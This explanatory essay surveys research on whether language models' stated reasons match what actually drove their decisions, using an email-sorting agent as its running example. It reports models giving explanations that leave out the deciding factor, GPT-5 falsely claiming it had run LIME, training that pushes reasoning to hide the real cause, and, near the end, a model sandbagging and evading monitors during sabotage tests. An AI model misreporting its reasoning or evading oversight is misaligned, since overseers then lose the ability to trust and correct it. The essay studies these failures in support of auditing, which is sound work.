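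Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A model that reasons before answering may draw on its reasoning text when it explains itself, which would account for some of the advantage of its own explanations. But the Gemma 3 models produce no such text, and their own explanations still had an advantage of 1.7 points, or 0.8 with all four model sizes included.

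I think this is evidence that explanations carry information about a model's habits, which is weaker than evidence that the model observed how it reached a decision. A model that generally treats a short tenure as the main risk will tend to write that about any employee and decide that way too, without needing access to the computation behind a particular answer. The other models explained their own identical answers without seeing the first model's labels for other items, so the test can't separate habit from introspection. Either way, the manager has some reason to ask the model that sorted the email rather than a competitor's, though she should expect only a small benefit.

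### Explanations that mislead every predictor

In 7.7% of pairs for GPT-5.2, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The predictors were wrong 18% of the time on average, so these pairs account for more than two fifths of their errors. A company that asked several models to check a rationale would therefore often find them agreeing on a wrong prediction.

In one of these cases, the traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 cited a principle of not taking active measures but swerved once the researchers swapped the men and women. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar reason on the same question and also swerved after the swap. Anyone who believed either explanation would have predicted no change in the decision.

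An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in a managerial job earned more than $50,000 a year. Its explanation gave her occupation as the main reason and didn't mention race or marital status. It then predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job, education and hours did not earn more than $50,000. Because race and marital status both differed, the pair doesn't show which one mattered.

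Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly struggle to put their use of task-relevant features into words, and less often hide a social bias. In the income data, changing race, sex or age made a highly misleading explanation no more likely than usual. Changing whether a cancer patient had received radiation therapy made such an explanation 1.83 times as likely.

The label "highly misleading" is slightly too strong, because it doesn't require that the predictors were right before they read the explanation, and they would have been wrong about some pairs without it. Each model also answered each item only once, so a model that was close to indifferent may have switched by chance. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 said that it was choosing arbitrarily, which might have been a faithful explanation, but the test couldn't count it as one.

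The models' stated confidence may help identify weaker explanations. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 16.8 points when the model reported high confidence, 8.9 at medium and 2.9 at low. All the commercial models showed a larger gain at high than at medium confidence, although across the whole study, answers given with higher confidence weren't more often right. The confidence field in the email record might therefore be a better guide to the quality of the rationale than to the accuracy of the label, but the company would have to check this on its own mail.

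### What inconsistent answers do to the score

Nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently on different runs. The agent labelled the archived email "spam" in 17 of 20 replays, so even an observer who knew its tendencies exactly would be right only 85% of the time. If accuracy without an explanation were 70%, the highest possible gain on such messages would be (0.85 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.50.

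Mayne and colleagues estimated this ceiling by running two models repeatedly and calculating how well a predictor would do if it always picked the most common answer. The ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the measured gains were about 35% for both. Most of the gap therefore comes from something other than variation between runs, such as explanations that leave out what matters or predictors that misread them.

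Herrewijnen and colleagues describe another problem for tests that compare similar inputs. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, so two nearly identical items may get different labels for a reason that no sensible explanation would mention. The ceiling doesn't account for this, because a model can react to the comma the same way on every run.

### Reasoning text compared with a rationale

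Some companies can't read a model's reasoning text and see only the explanation in its answer. Mayne and colleagues compared the two using the Qwen 3 models, whose reasoning is fully visible. The explanations consistently improved predictions of the model's further decisions more than the reasoning text did. One possible cause is length, since the reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135. Another is that the prompt asked for the factors that mattered in the decision, but only as part of the explanation.

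Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found the opposite for three older models with seven or eight billion parameters. These models answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. Giving GPT-5 mini the models' step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while giving it a rationale written after the answer raised its accuracy by 3 to 4.5 points.

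The difference probably comes from the task. One model wrote in its reasoning that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, which settled a follow-up question about when that office was founded. Such a sentence describes the passage, so it can help predict the answers of any model that reads the passage. Hong and Roth found that the Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. Sorting an email is closer to the decisions that Mayne and colleagues studied, so their result is the better guide here, although it comes from one model family.

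The researchers varied the order of the explanation and the label at random and reported the combined result, so the company can't use their study to decide whether the explanation should come first.

### Models as stand-ins for people

These studies mostly use models as predictors because people are expensive. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, argue that a model may solve the task itself and hardly use the explanation. They asked models to predict the output of text classifiers, and chose test items so that each classifier was wrong on half of them. A predictor that sorted every item correctly would therefore match the classifier 50% of the time. Predictors given only the task and the class names matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, so they had made many of the same mistakes without any information about the classifier.

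Adding explanations changed few predictions. For a classifier that recognises professions, one method described "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another used words such as "professor" and "faculty", which counted against that class. The average scores were identical. Explanations helped more on a harder task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

One possible remedy is to tell the predictor to imitate the model instead of solving the task, as the prompt does in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on training models to explain themselves better. But Poché and colleagues found that an instruction of this kind generally lowered the scores.

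This criticism casts only limited doubt on the positive results of Mayne and colleagues, because a predictor that ignores explanations performs equally well with and without them. If their predictors did this, the reported gains would understate the true value of the explanations. The choice of predictor still matters, since the three weaker ones gained 11 to 12 points from explanations, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash gained about 5. After normalizing, the gains are about a third for the weaker predictors and a quarter for the stronger ones, so the difference is smaller but remains.

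Explanations may help people less than they help models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some volunteers changed a correct prediction because of a detail that sounded relevant, such as a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs. The model judge agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, so a gain measured with models is weak evidence of how much the same explanation would help a manager.

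### When an unmentioned factor decides

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure to questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. The gain was −0.083 for Qwen3.5-9B and −0.190 for Gemma-4-12B. Only the second figure is clearly below zero, and each comes from 100 questions or fewer. Still, the results suggest that explanations can help on average but be useless or harmful when something they don't mention decided the answer.

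Luo and colleagues propose changing the answer to fit the explanation. A second model lists the details that the explanation didn't cite and deletes them from the input, and the first model answers again. This raised the gain to 0.211 and 0.125, although both confidence intervals extend to zero. For the archived email, the second model would delete the free address and the failed search, because the rationale mentioned only threats and a deadline. The replay suggests that the agent would then usually choose another label. The method requires extra model calls for every message, and it could delete something the agent needs, such as the sender's address in a real scam.

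### Testing the company's own rationales

The email company can run the test on mail that the agent has already sorted, so the test requires no further calls to the agent. The engineer picks 300 pairs of similar messages. A reviewer sees the first message and its label and predicts the label of the second. The reviewer then reads the stored rationale for the first message and predicts again.

The engineer should include many pairs in which the two labels differ. If nearly all pairs shared a label, a reviewer could do very well by always predicting no change. Poché and colleagues also recommend including more of the model's errors. When the model sorts mail correctly, a reviewer can predict its decisions just by knowing how to sort mail.

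Suppose the reviewer gets 210 predictions right without the rationales and 237 with them, a normalized gain of 0.30. If the rationales corrected 39 predictions and spoiled 12, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.15 to 0.45. The engineer then looks separately at the mail from free addresses:

| Messages | Pairs | Right without rationale | Right with rationale | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
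| From free addresses | 60 | 36 | 30 | −0.25 |
| All others | 240 | 174 | 207 | 0.50 |
| Total | 300 | 210 | 237 | 0.30 |

The overall figure would give the manager false confidence in the rationale for the archived email, because that email belongs to the group where rationales make predictions worse. Even in the better group, some rationales will be wrong. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough when safety depends on the worst case. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider models' explanations insufficient on their own when a system makes high-stakes decisions autonomously.

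None of these experiments involved a running agent. In the main study, the models received all the facts in one prompt, whereas the email agent first searches the customer database and uses what it finds. The engineer must therefore decide whether to show the reviewer the search result for the second message. If the reviewer sees it, the test measures how well the rationale predicts the labelling step. Otherwise, the reviewer also has to guess what the search returned, and a wrong prediction may have nothing to do with the rationale.

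## Comparing stated reasons with what moved the label

A rationale that fails to predict the agent's next decisions must be missing something, but the failure doesn't show what. To find out, researchers measure how much each part of the input influenced the label, without relying on anything the model wrote, and compare the result with the stated reason. The replay of the archived email did this on a small scale. Doing it for thousands of items requires one number per feature, but in the replay the separate effects of the address and the failed search added up to far more than their joint effect of 80 points.

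### SHAP values

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, gives each of the two features a share of the 80 points, and the shares sum to 80. The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it to divide a group's winnings among its members. It starts with every feature absent, introduces them one at a time, records how many points each adds, and averages each feature's points over all possible orders.

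For the email, "absent" means that the sender's address is removed and the search returns "customer since 2021" instead of failing. With both absent, the agent outputs "spam" in 5% of runs. Restoring only the address raises this to 15%, restoring only the failed search raises it to 10%, and restoring both raises it to 85%.

| Order | Points added by the address | Points added by the failed search |
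|---|---|---|
| Address first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 85 − 15 = 70 |
| Failed search first | 85 − 10 = 75 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 42.5 | 37.5 |

For M features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i, and v(S) is the probability of the label when only the features in S are present.

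A rationale that named only the threat and the deadline would match these values poorly. But the values make it look as if there were two separate causes of medium strength, while the full table of replays showed that neither had much effect without the other. The values also depend on what "absent" means. If the engineer had left the search result blank instead of inserting a customer record, they would probably have been different.

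### Financial records

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) compared SHAP values with the explanations that four small open models gave for their predictions. The models estimated whether Polish companies would go bankrupt within a year, whether borrowers would repay their loans, and whether finance workers in Hong Kong would let their licences lapse.

The researchers computed SHAP values for 250 records per task. Testing every combination of 21 features would take about two million versions of one record, so they sampled four random orders of the features and used five typical records to fill in absent values. This took 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls per loan application and about 1.32 million for the whole study.

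They then checked the direction of each numeric feature's effect. The effect counted as positive if the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral in between. Separately, they gave the model the feature's name and asked whether its impact would be positive, negative or neutral, with or without a short explanation.

| Model | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, answer with explanation |
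|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Random guessing would give 33%. On the bankruptcy task, Qwen and Mistral each got the direction of their own most important feature's effect backwards. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models rely on what a feature's name suggests, such as "cash" or "profit", and propose replacing feature names with codes in the prompt.

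These results are weaker evidence against rationales than they look. The models gave their general view of a feature rather than explaining a decision about a particular company, so the study tests whether a model can describe how it generally uses features. The question was also ambiguous, because a model asked about a feature's "impact on the classification task" might answer "positive" to mean that the feature is good for the company or that it is useful for the prediction. And the models were poor classifiers, so they had little method to describe. On average, they ranked a random positive case above a random negative one only 53% to 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

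### Matching records

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested much more capable models on entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records describe the same thing. An agent that searches a customer database has a similar problem. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets of products, restaurants, books and other items.

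Along with its answer, the model gave each feature an importance score and proposed a changed pair of records that would reverse the answer. The researchers checked both by running the model again. To test the scores, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of features, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and plotted the model's F1 score at each stage. A small area under this curve means the features the model ranked highest did matter. They also counted how often the proposed changes reversed the answer.

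Three existing methods went through the same checks. All three use perturbation, which means they change the input many times and record how the model's answer changes.

| Test | Models' own explanations | Perturbation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Area after removing whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Area after removing single words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | Below 0.1 |
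| Proposed field changes that reversed the answer | 63–81% | 82–100% |

The comparison somewhat favours perturbation methods, because they find explanations through the same kind of experiment that the researchers used to score them. One of them, CERTA, copies values from a third record until the answer flips, so its proposed changes always worked. This advantage doesn't affect the models' own figures. Depending on the conditions, 19% to 37% of the changes that a model said would reverse its answer did not.

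The importance scores also depended on the prompt. The researchers tried a plain prompt, a step-by-step prompt and one with ten worked examples. For Claude and for Llama, the rankings from different prompts often had a correlation between 0 and 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For GPT-5, the correlation was about 0.6.

Teofili and colleagues then asked each model how it had produced its scores and read 20 replies per model. GPT-5 usually wrote that it had run LIME, a perturbation method, and quoted the formulas, but it could not have made the repeated calls that LIME requires. In several replies it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb resembling LIME and wrote that it had not run LIME itself. Llama's account changed from record to record.

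Claude's explanations also scored much worse when its answer was wrong, unless the prompt contained worked examples. The other two models showed almost no such difference. This would matter to a manager, who mostly asks about wrong labels, but Claude's lower scores may partly reflect how the test works. It checks for a fall in accuracy, which can't happen when the answer is already wrong.

### Using the rationale as a list of suspects

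A perturbation method needs many calls for each item. At the 440 calls that the finance study used, explaining a thousand emails a night would take 440,000 calls. Teofili and colleagues propose a hybrid, ELLMER, that uses the model's own explanations to decide where to look:

1. It collects the highest-ranked features from three explanations, one for each type of prompt.
2. It keeps those that appear most often, up to half of the fields or five single words.
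3. If the model gave these features too small a share of the total importance, it adds more.
4. A perturbation method then tests only the features on this list.

The results were nearly as good as those of full perturbation. With CERTA, the average difference in the faithfulness score was 0.01. The paper's abstract reports up to a tenfold reduction, while its results section reports 10 to 100 times fewer tokens.

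The second step is the weak point. If all three explanations of the archived email ranked the threat, the deadline and the amount highest, the address might never get onto the list. The email company could avoid this by always also testing the sender and the search result, since it already knows they can matter.

### Reading the model's hidden states

Experiments on the input don't show how the model got from the email to the label. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, and revises that list at each layer before it outputs anything. Anyone who has the model's weights can read and change these lists.

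Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, use this to test an explanation that a model wrote after choosing a label. The method has three steps:

1. A second model extracts the concepts that the explanation cites, such as "business" for a news article. It may choose only from a list prepared beforehand.
2. For each concept, the researchers take the average hidden state of texts that contain it and subtract the average for texts that don't. The difference is a direction that represents the concept. They remove this direction from the model's hidden states in increasing amounts and measure what happens to the probability of the label.
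3. The score is the share of cited concepts that turn out to matter. If an explanation cites four and removing three of them has an effect, it scores 75%.

(As printed, the formula counts a concept as important if removing it raises the probability of the label. That is probably a slip in the sign.)

Bhan and colleagues tested four open models on news articles and on clauses from legal contracts:

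| Model | News, label right | News, label wrong | Contracts, label right | Contracts, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

Explanations of correct labels usually scored higher, with two exceptions, and the largest model's explanations were not the most faithful. The differences between models are so large that a company could not rely on a figure from a similar model and would have to test its own model.

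The score doesn't account for anything an explanation leaves out. Suppose the threat in the archived email raised the probability of "spam" by two percentage points and the free address raised it by forty. A rationale that mentioned only the threat would score 100%. The planted-cue experiments have the opposite weakness, since they detect omissions but don't check whether the stated reasons are true.

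### When the answer settles

Hidden states can also show where in the reasoning text a model's answer becomes fixed. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) first located this point without using hidden states. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its answer and confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, and the answer stayed the same from there on.

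This sentence came after only 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma 4 26B, depending on the dataset, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. The remaining text often read like deliberation, with doubts about the answer and repeated checks, but it had little effect on the outcome.

To test this, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the turning point, the final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after that point. When they changed 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text therefore mattered much less, but corrupting half its numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers.

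Cutting and re-running is slow, so the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, to detect the turning point as the model writes. On one mathematics dataset, the probe for gpt-oss-20b located the turning point to within two sentences in 92% of cases. The probe for Gemma did so in 62% of cases and missed the turning point altogether in a quarter.

The email agent's label may have been fixed before the agent wrote "Could be legal, but looks like a scam," even though that line reads as if it weighed two classes. Scalena and colleagues studied only mathematics, logic and science questions, and excluded every question the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Many emails would be excluded by the same rule. If the email company runs an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, its engineer can make the agent label an email without reasoning. If the label is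 the same as usual, the agent did not need its reasoning text to reach it.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that tries to detect unfaithful reasoning directly. It translates a model's hidden states into the words they make the model more likely to output, then trains a classifier on how these words change as the reasoning proceeds. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful texts and on unfaithful texts, was about 0.74 on two open models, compared with about 0.65 for the best earlier methods.

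This is still low for an auditor. If 100 of 1,000 reasoning texts are unfaithful and the detector is right 74% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful texts, it flags 74 unfaithful texts and 234 faithful ones, so about three in four flags are false.

### What customers of hosted models can use

Most companies that buy access to a hosted model can use only the methods that work from outside:

| Method | What it needs | Possible with a hosted model |
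|---|---|---|
| SHAP and other perturbation methods | Many calls with altered inputs | Yes, at a cost |
| ELLMER | Three explanations and a smaller number of altered inputs | Yes |
| Cutting reasoning text short | The full reasoning text and a way to make the model continue from part of it | No, with the main providers |
| NeuroFaith | Hidden states, a way to change them, and texts labelled by concept | No |
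| Probes and other detectors that read hidden states | Hidden states and labelled examples | No |

The providers could run all of these tests on their own models, but a customer would have to trust the results they report.

### Whether these tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for a model's explanations of itself, partly because answers vary between runs. Repeating the runs solves most of this problem. Teofili and colleagues ran everything five times at temperature zero, and their results varied by less than 5%. This suggests that the averages are stable, but individual answers can still change from run to run.

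Another of their concerns is that an answer can change because of a trivial edit, such as a missing comma, or because of unnatural wording. The entity-resolution study tested both kinds of explanation with the same deletions on the same models, and the perturbation methods still did better under all three prompts, so this sensitivity can't easily explain the gap. It may have made the gap larger, however. A method that searches for anything that changes the answer will sometimes pick out a comma, which would be a faithful explanation but of no use to the manager.

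Another objection to removal tests is that they assume each part of the input acts independently. This is a serious problem for tests that remove one feature at a time. If two features are each enough to produce the label, removing either one leaves the label unchanged, so a correct rationale that named one of them would fail the test. Herrewijnen and colleagues overlook this when they suggest that an unchanged answer shows the explanation to be unfaithful. SHAP handles such cases better because it tests features in combination.

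Finally, they note that models sometimes ignore the input and answer from what they learned in training. For example, a model may still name a sentiment after someone has deleted every emotional word. That doesn't seem to have happened much in the entity-resolution study, since removing the right fields made performance collapse.

The objection therefore applies more to single runs, single removals and scores read in isolation than to the whole approach. Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A company that accepts this needs a way to find out which of its explanations are unfaithful, even if the method is imperfect.

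### Training models to report influences

When researchers can measure what influenced a model's answer without asking the model, they can use those measurements to train it to explain its answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, remove part of an input, such as the line "Hint: B", and record whether the model's answer changes and to what. They then train a copy of the model to predict this result from the original input. For the archived email, the trained copy might write, "Without the sender's address, the label would be legal."

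Li and colleagues give the most detail on another task, describing what kind of text activates a given pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B. A copy of Llama trained for this task scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 40.1 for an untrained copy and 58.5 for looking up the most similar training example. Qwen3-8B, trained in the same way to explain Llama, scored 70.3. Li and colleagues attribute Llama's lead over Qwen partly to a model's privileged access to its own workings. But two sister versions of Llama 3.1 8B did just as well as the model itself, at 77.0 and 77.1, so similar internals seem to be enough. Li and colleagues report the same kind of advantage for predicting the effect of removed words, and Mayne and colleagues found a small one when they swapped explanations between models.

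This approach would appeal to a company because it would run most of the experiments only once. Li and colleagues used tens of thousands of training examples. Replaying 10,000 emails at 40 calls each would take 400,000 calls, fewer than one night of SHAP at 440 calls per email. The trained copy could then estimate influences for every new message, although the engineer would have to keep checking it against new replays.

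In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained known preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The training data contained 5,000 choices by 100 invented characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character weighed five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, using random weights that never appeared in the training text. The researchers then worked out from 5,000 new choices which weights the models were using, and in separate conversations asked the models to state them.

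| Model | Before learning the preferences | After learning them | After practice in reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The figures are correlations between stated and actual weights. The weights were random, so general knowledge about flats couldn't have helped, and the first column shows that it didn't. The models were trained on half of the characters and tested on the other half.

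This is some of the best evidence that a model can report what drives its decisions, but such reports are still far from reliable rationales. A correlation of 0.54 means the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the real ones, and 0.74 means about 55%. The models also reported how they decide in general, while the email manager wants to know about one message, for which a usually minor factor may have been decisive. Plunkett and colleagues report that the practice also improved reports of preferences the models already had, and they take no position on whether the models were introspecting.

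### Confessions

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the confession as a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts. A separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Willison (2026) quotes four of the OpenAI researchers, who compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can report its own misdeed and still keep the reward for it.

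In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count in brackets after each sentence, although some counts were wrong, and then wrote in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in 4.4% of cases on average. Because this figure includes cases in which the model behaved well, the share of violations it did not admit depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 8.8% if it broke them in half of all cases and about 22% if it did so in a fifth.

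OpenAI also trained a model with a scorer that was easy to fool. The model's answers got worse as it learned to trick the scorer, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI thinks this is because a truthful account with evidence is easier to write than a convincing false one. That may stop being true for more capable models. A scorer can check an admission against the transcript, but to check a report that everything went well, it has to search the work for faults.

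Most of the missed violations occurred because the instructions were unclear or the model hadn't detected its mistake. This limits how useful confessions are to the email company. An agent that mistakes a complaint for a scam hasn't detected a violation, so it would probably report that it had applied SPAM-2 correctly. Confessions are better suited to an agent that skipped the customer search and invented a result.

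### Questioning the hidden states

Another approach is to train a second model, called an oracle, to answer questions about the first model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle read the model's activations and correctly identified the word, "tree". In principle, an engineer could ask such an oracle what the email agent treated as important when it chose the label.

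*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. For the archived email, it might recover the words "return my $240 within 14 days" and guess from them that the agent suspected a scam, as an outsider reading the email would. The paper proposes better training conversations and using activations from several layers at once, but calls these only a partial remedy. Customers of hosted models can't use an oracle because it needs access to hidden states.

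### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

Training can also make an agent's stated reasons less informative. Suppose the email company fine-tunes its agent and lowers the reward by 0.30 whenever the reasoning text mentions the sender's free address, because staff consider that a bad reason. Suppose also that the agent gets 90% of labels right if it uses the address and 80% if it doesn't.

| What the model does | Reward |
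|---|---|
| Uses the address and mentions it | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Doesn't use the address | 0.80 |
| Uses the address and doesn't mention it | 0.90 |

The company wanted the second result, but training pushes the model towards the third, in which its labels still depend on the address but its reasoning text no longer shows this. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI warned of this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Confessions avoid the problem because the model isn't punished for what it admits.

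A company can create the same pressure without meaning to. If staff rate rationales for how sensible they sound and the engineer trains the model on those ratings, it learns to write plausible rationales, whether or not they are faithful. Rewarding the model for matching the results of replays would be safer, because it can't change those results by wording its rationale better.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model's monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning text, had decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating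 information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide something, an instruction that no one gives an email sorter. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning text, and it reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The findings still weaken one argument for relying on reasoning text, namely that a model can't easily control what it writes there. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-signed a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

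OpenAI's overview doesn't give a cause, and training pressure on the reasoning text is only one possible cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass a token through the same layers several times and so allow more computation without more text. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed mainly because other companies might take the technique further, not because it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit its models without relying on their chain of thought.

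## Whether reasons help people and models find the fault

An unfaithful reason can still help an engineer if it happens to lead to the right line of the log, and a faithful one adds little if the engineer would have looked there anyway. The usefulness of reasons therefore has to be tested separately from their faithfulness, by comparing whether debuggers who have both the reasons and the log find the fault more often, or sooner, than those who have only the log.

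The log alone is enough to find some faults. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark of faults planted in agent runs, and rates a failing tool as easy to find because its span records an error. The log for the archived email recorded no error, since every step finished with "success".

### Failure attribution

Failure attribution is the search for the component or step that made a run fail. To test it, researchers give a model, called the judge, the record of a failed run and compare its answer with a stored label. The labels come either from people who read the run or from researchers who planted the error. Much of the current work builds on three datasets from 2025.

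For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 runs in OpenTelemetry format from agents that answered research questions or repaired software. Four annotators who knew software and logs marked the span and type of 841 errors, and the judge has to identify both correctly.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The judge names one agent and one step. In their definition, a step is decisive if replacing its action with a correct one would turn the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts:

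t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Here τ is the original run, τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run with step t corrected, and Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success. Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs and imagining the correction. They needed 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure.

The third dataset, MAST, by Mert Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley, sorts failures by kind. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they derived 14 kinds of failure from 150 runs and then built a dataset of more than 1,600 runs.

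| | TRAIL | Who&When | MAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's task | Find every error and its type | Name the faulty agent and step | Say which kinds of failure occurred |
| Agreement between annotators | Reviewers changed about 5% of spans | Each annotator was unsure of 15–30% of labels; discussion settled them | Cohen's kappa of 0.88 |
| Best first score | 18% on research runs, 5% on software runs | 53.5% for the agent, 14.2% for the step | Doesn't test location |

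The agreement figures measure different things. TRAIL's reviewers checked existing labels, and people probably change fewer labels that way than they would disagree with if they labeled from scratch.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists MAST's 14 kinds of failure, one of which is stated reasoning that contradicts the action. In an example from TRAIL, an agent wrote that it would call its search agent, but its code only printed the task. Someone debugging the agent can spot this at once if they have the reasoning text. With only the code, they would see a pointless print command and have to guess what the agent was supposed to do.

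### Naming the agent and naming the step

Random guessing on Who&When would identify the right agent about 21% of the time and the right step about 12% of the time, averaged over the same conditions as the best scores. The best method of 2025 was therefore far better than chance at identifying the agent but hardly better at identifying the step.

A ten-step run shows why the step is harder to find. Suppose the company sorts mail with several cooperating agents, and the customer's complaint includes an order number.

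| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Asks for a check on the sender |
| 2 | Searcher | Looks up the email address: no match |
| 3 | Searcher | Looks up the address again without capitals: no match |
| 4 | Searcher | Reports "not a customer" |
| 5 | Reader | Summarises the email without the order number |
| 6 | Classifier | Chooses "spam" |
| 7 | Checker | Approves the label without opening the email |
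| 8 | Coordinator | Accepts the label |
| 9 | Archiver | Archives the email |
| 10 | Coordinator | Reports success |

A judge may soon suspect the searcher, one of six agents, but the searcher acted three times. At step 2 it should have looked up the order number, and at step 4 it reported more than its searches had shown. Correcting either step might have saved the email. A judge that always recognised the searcher and guessed among its three steps would score 100% for identifying the agent and 33% for identifying the step.

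The right answer also depends on the rule for choosing the decisive step. Under the Who&When definition, it is step 2 if looking up the order number would have made the run succeed. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) likewise instructs its judge to choose the step that introduced a mistake over later steps that repeat it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its benchmark, TraceElephant. If a later component is responsible for catching a mistake, the decisive step is the one where that component fails to catch it. Under this rule, the decisive step is step 7 and the faulty agent is the checker.

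Even when experts follow the same rule, they disagree more about which step was at fault than about which agent was. In the first round of labelling for TraceElephant, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like Cohen's kappa, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

Early mistakes are especially hard to find because their effects appear later. In one of TraceElephant's three systems, the judge found 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. Mistakes are also harder to find in long runs. On the longest Who&When runs (93 to 130 steps), every method that Zhang and colleagues tried scored close to zero at identifying the decisive step.

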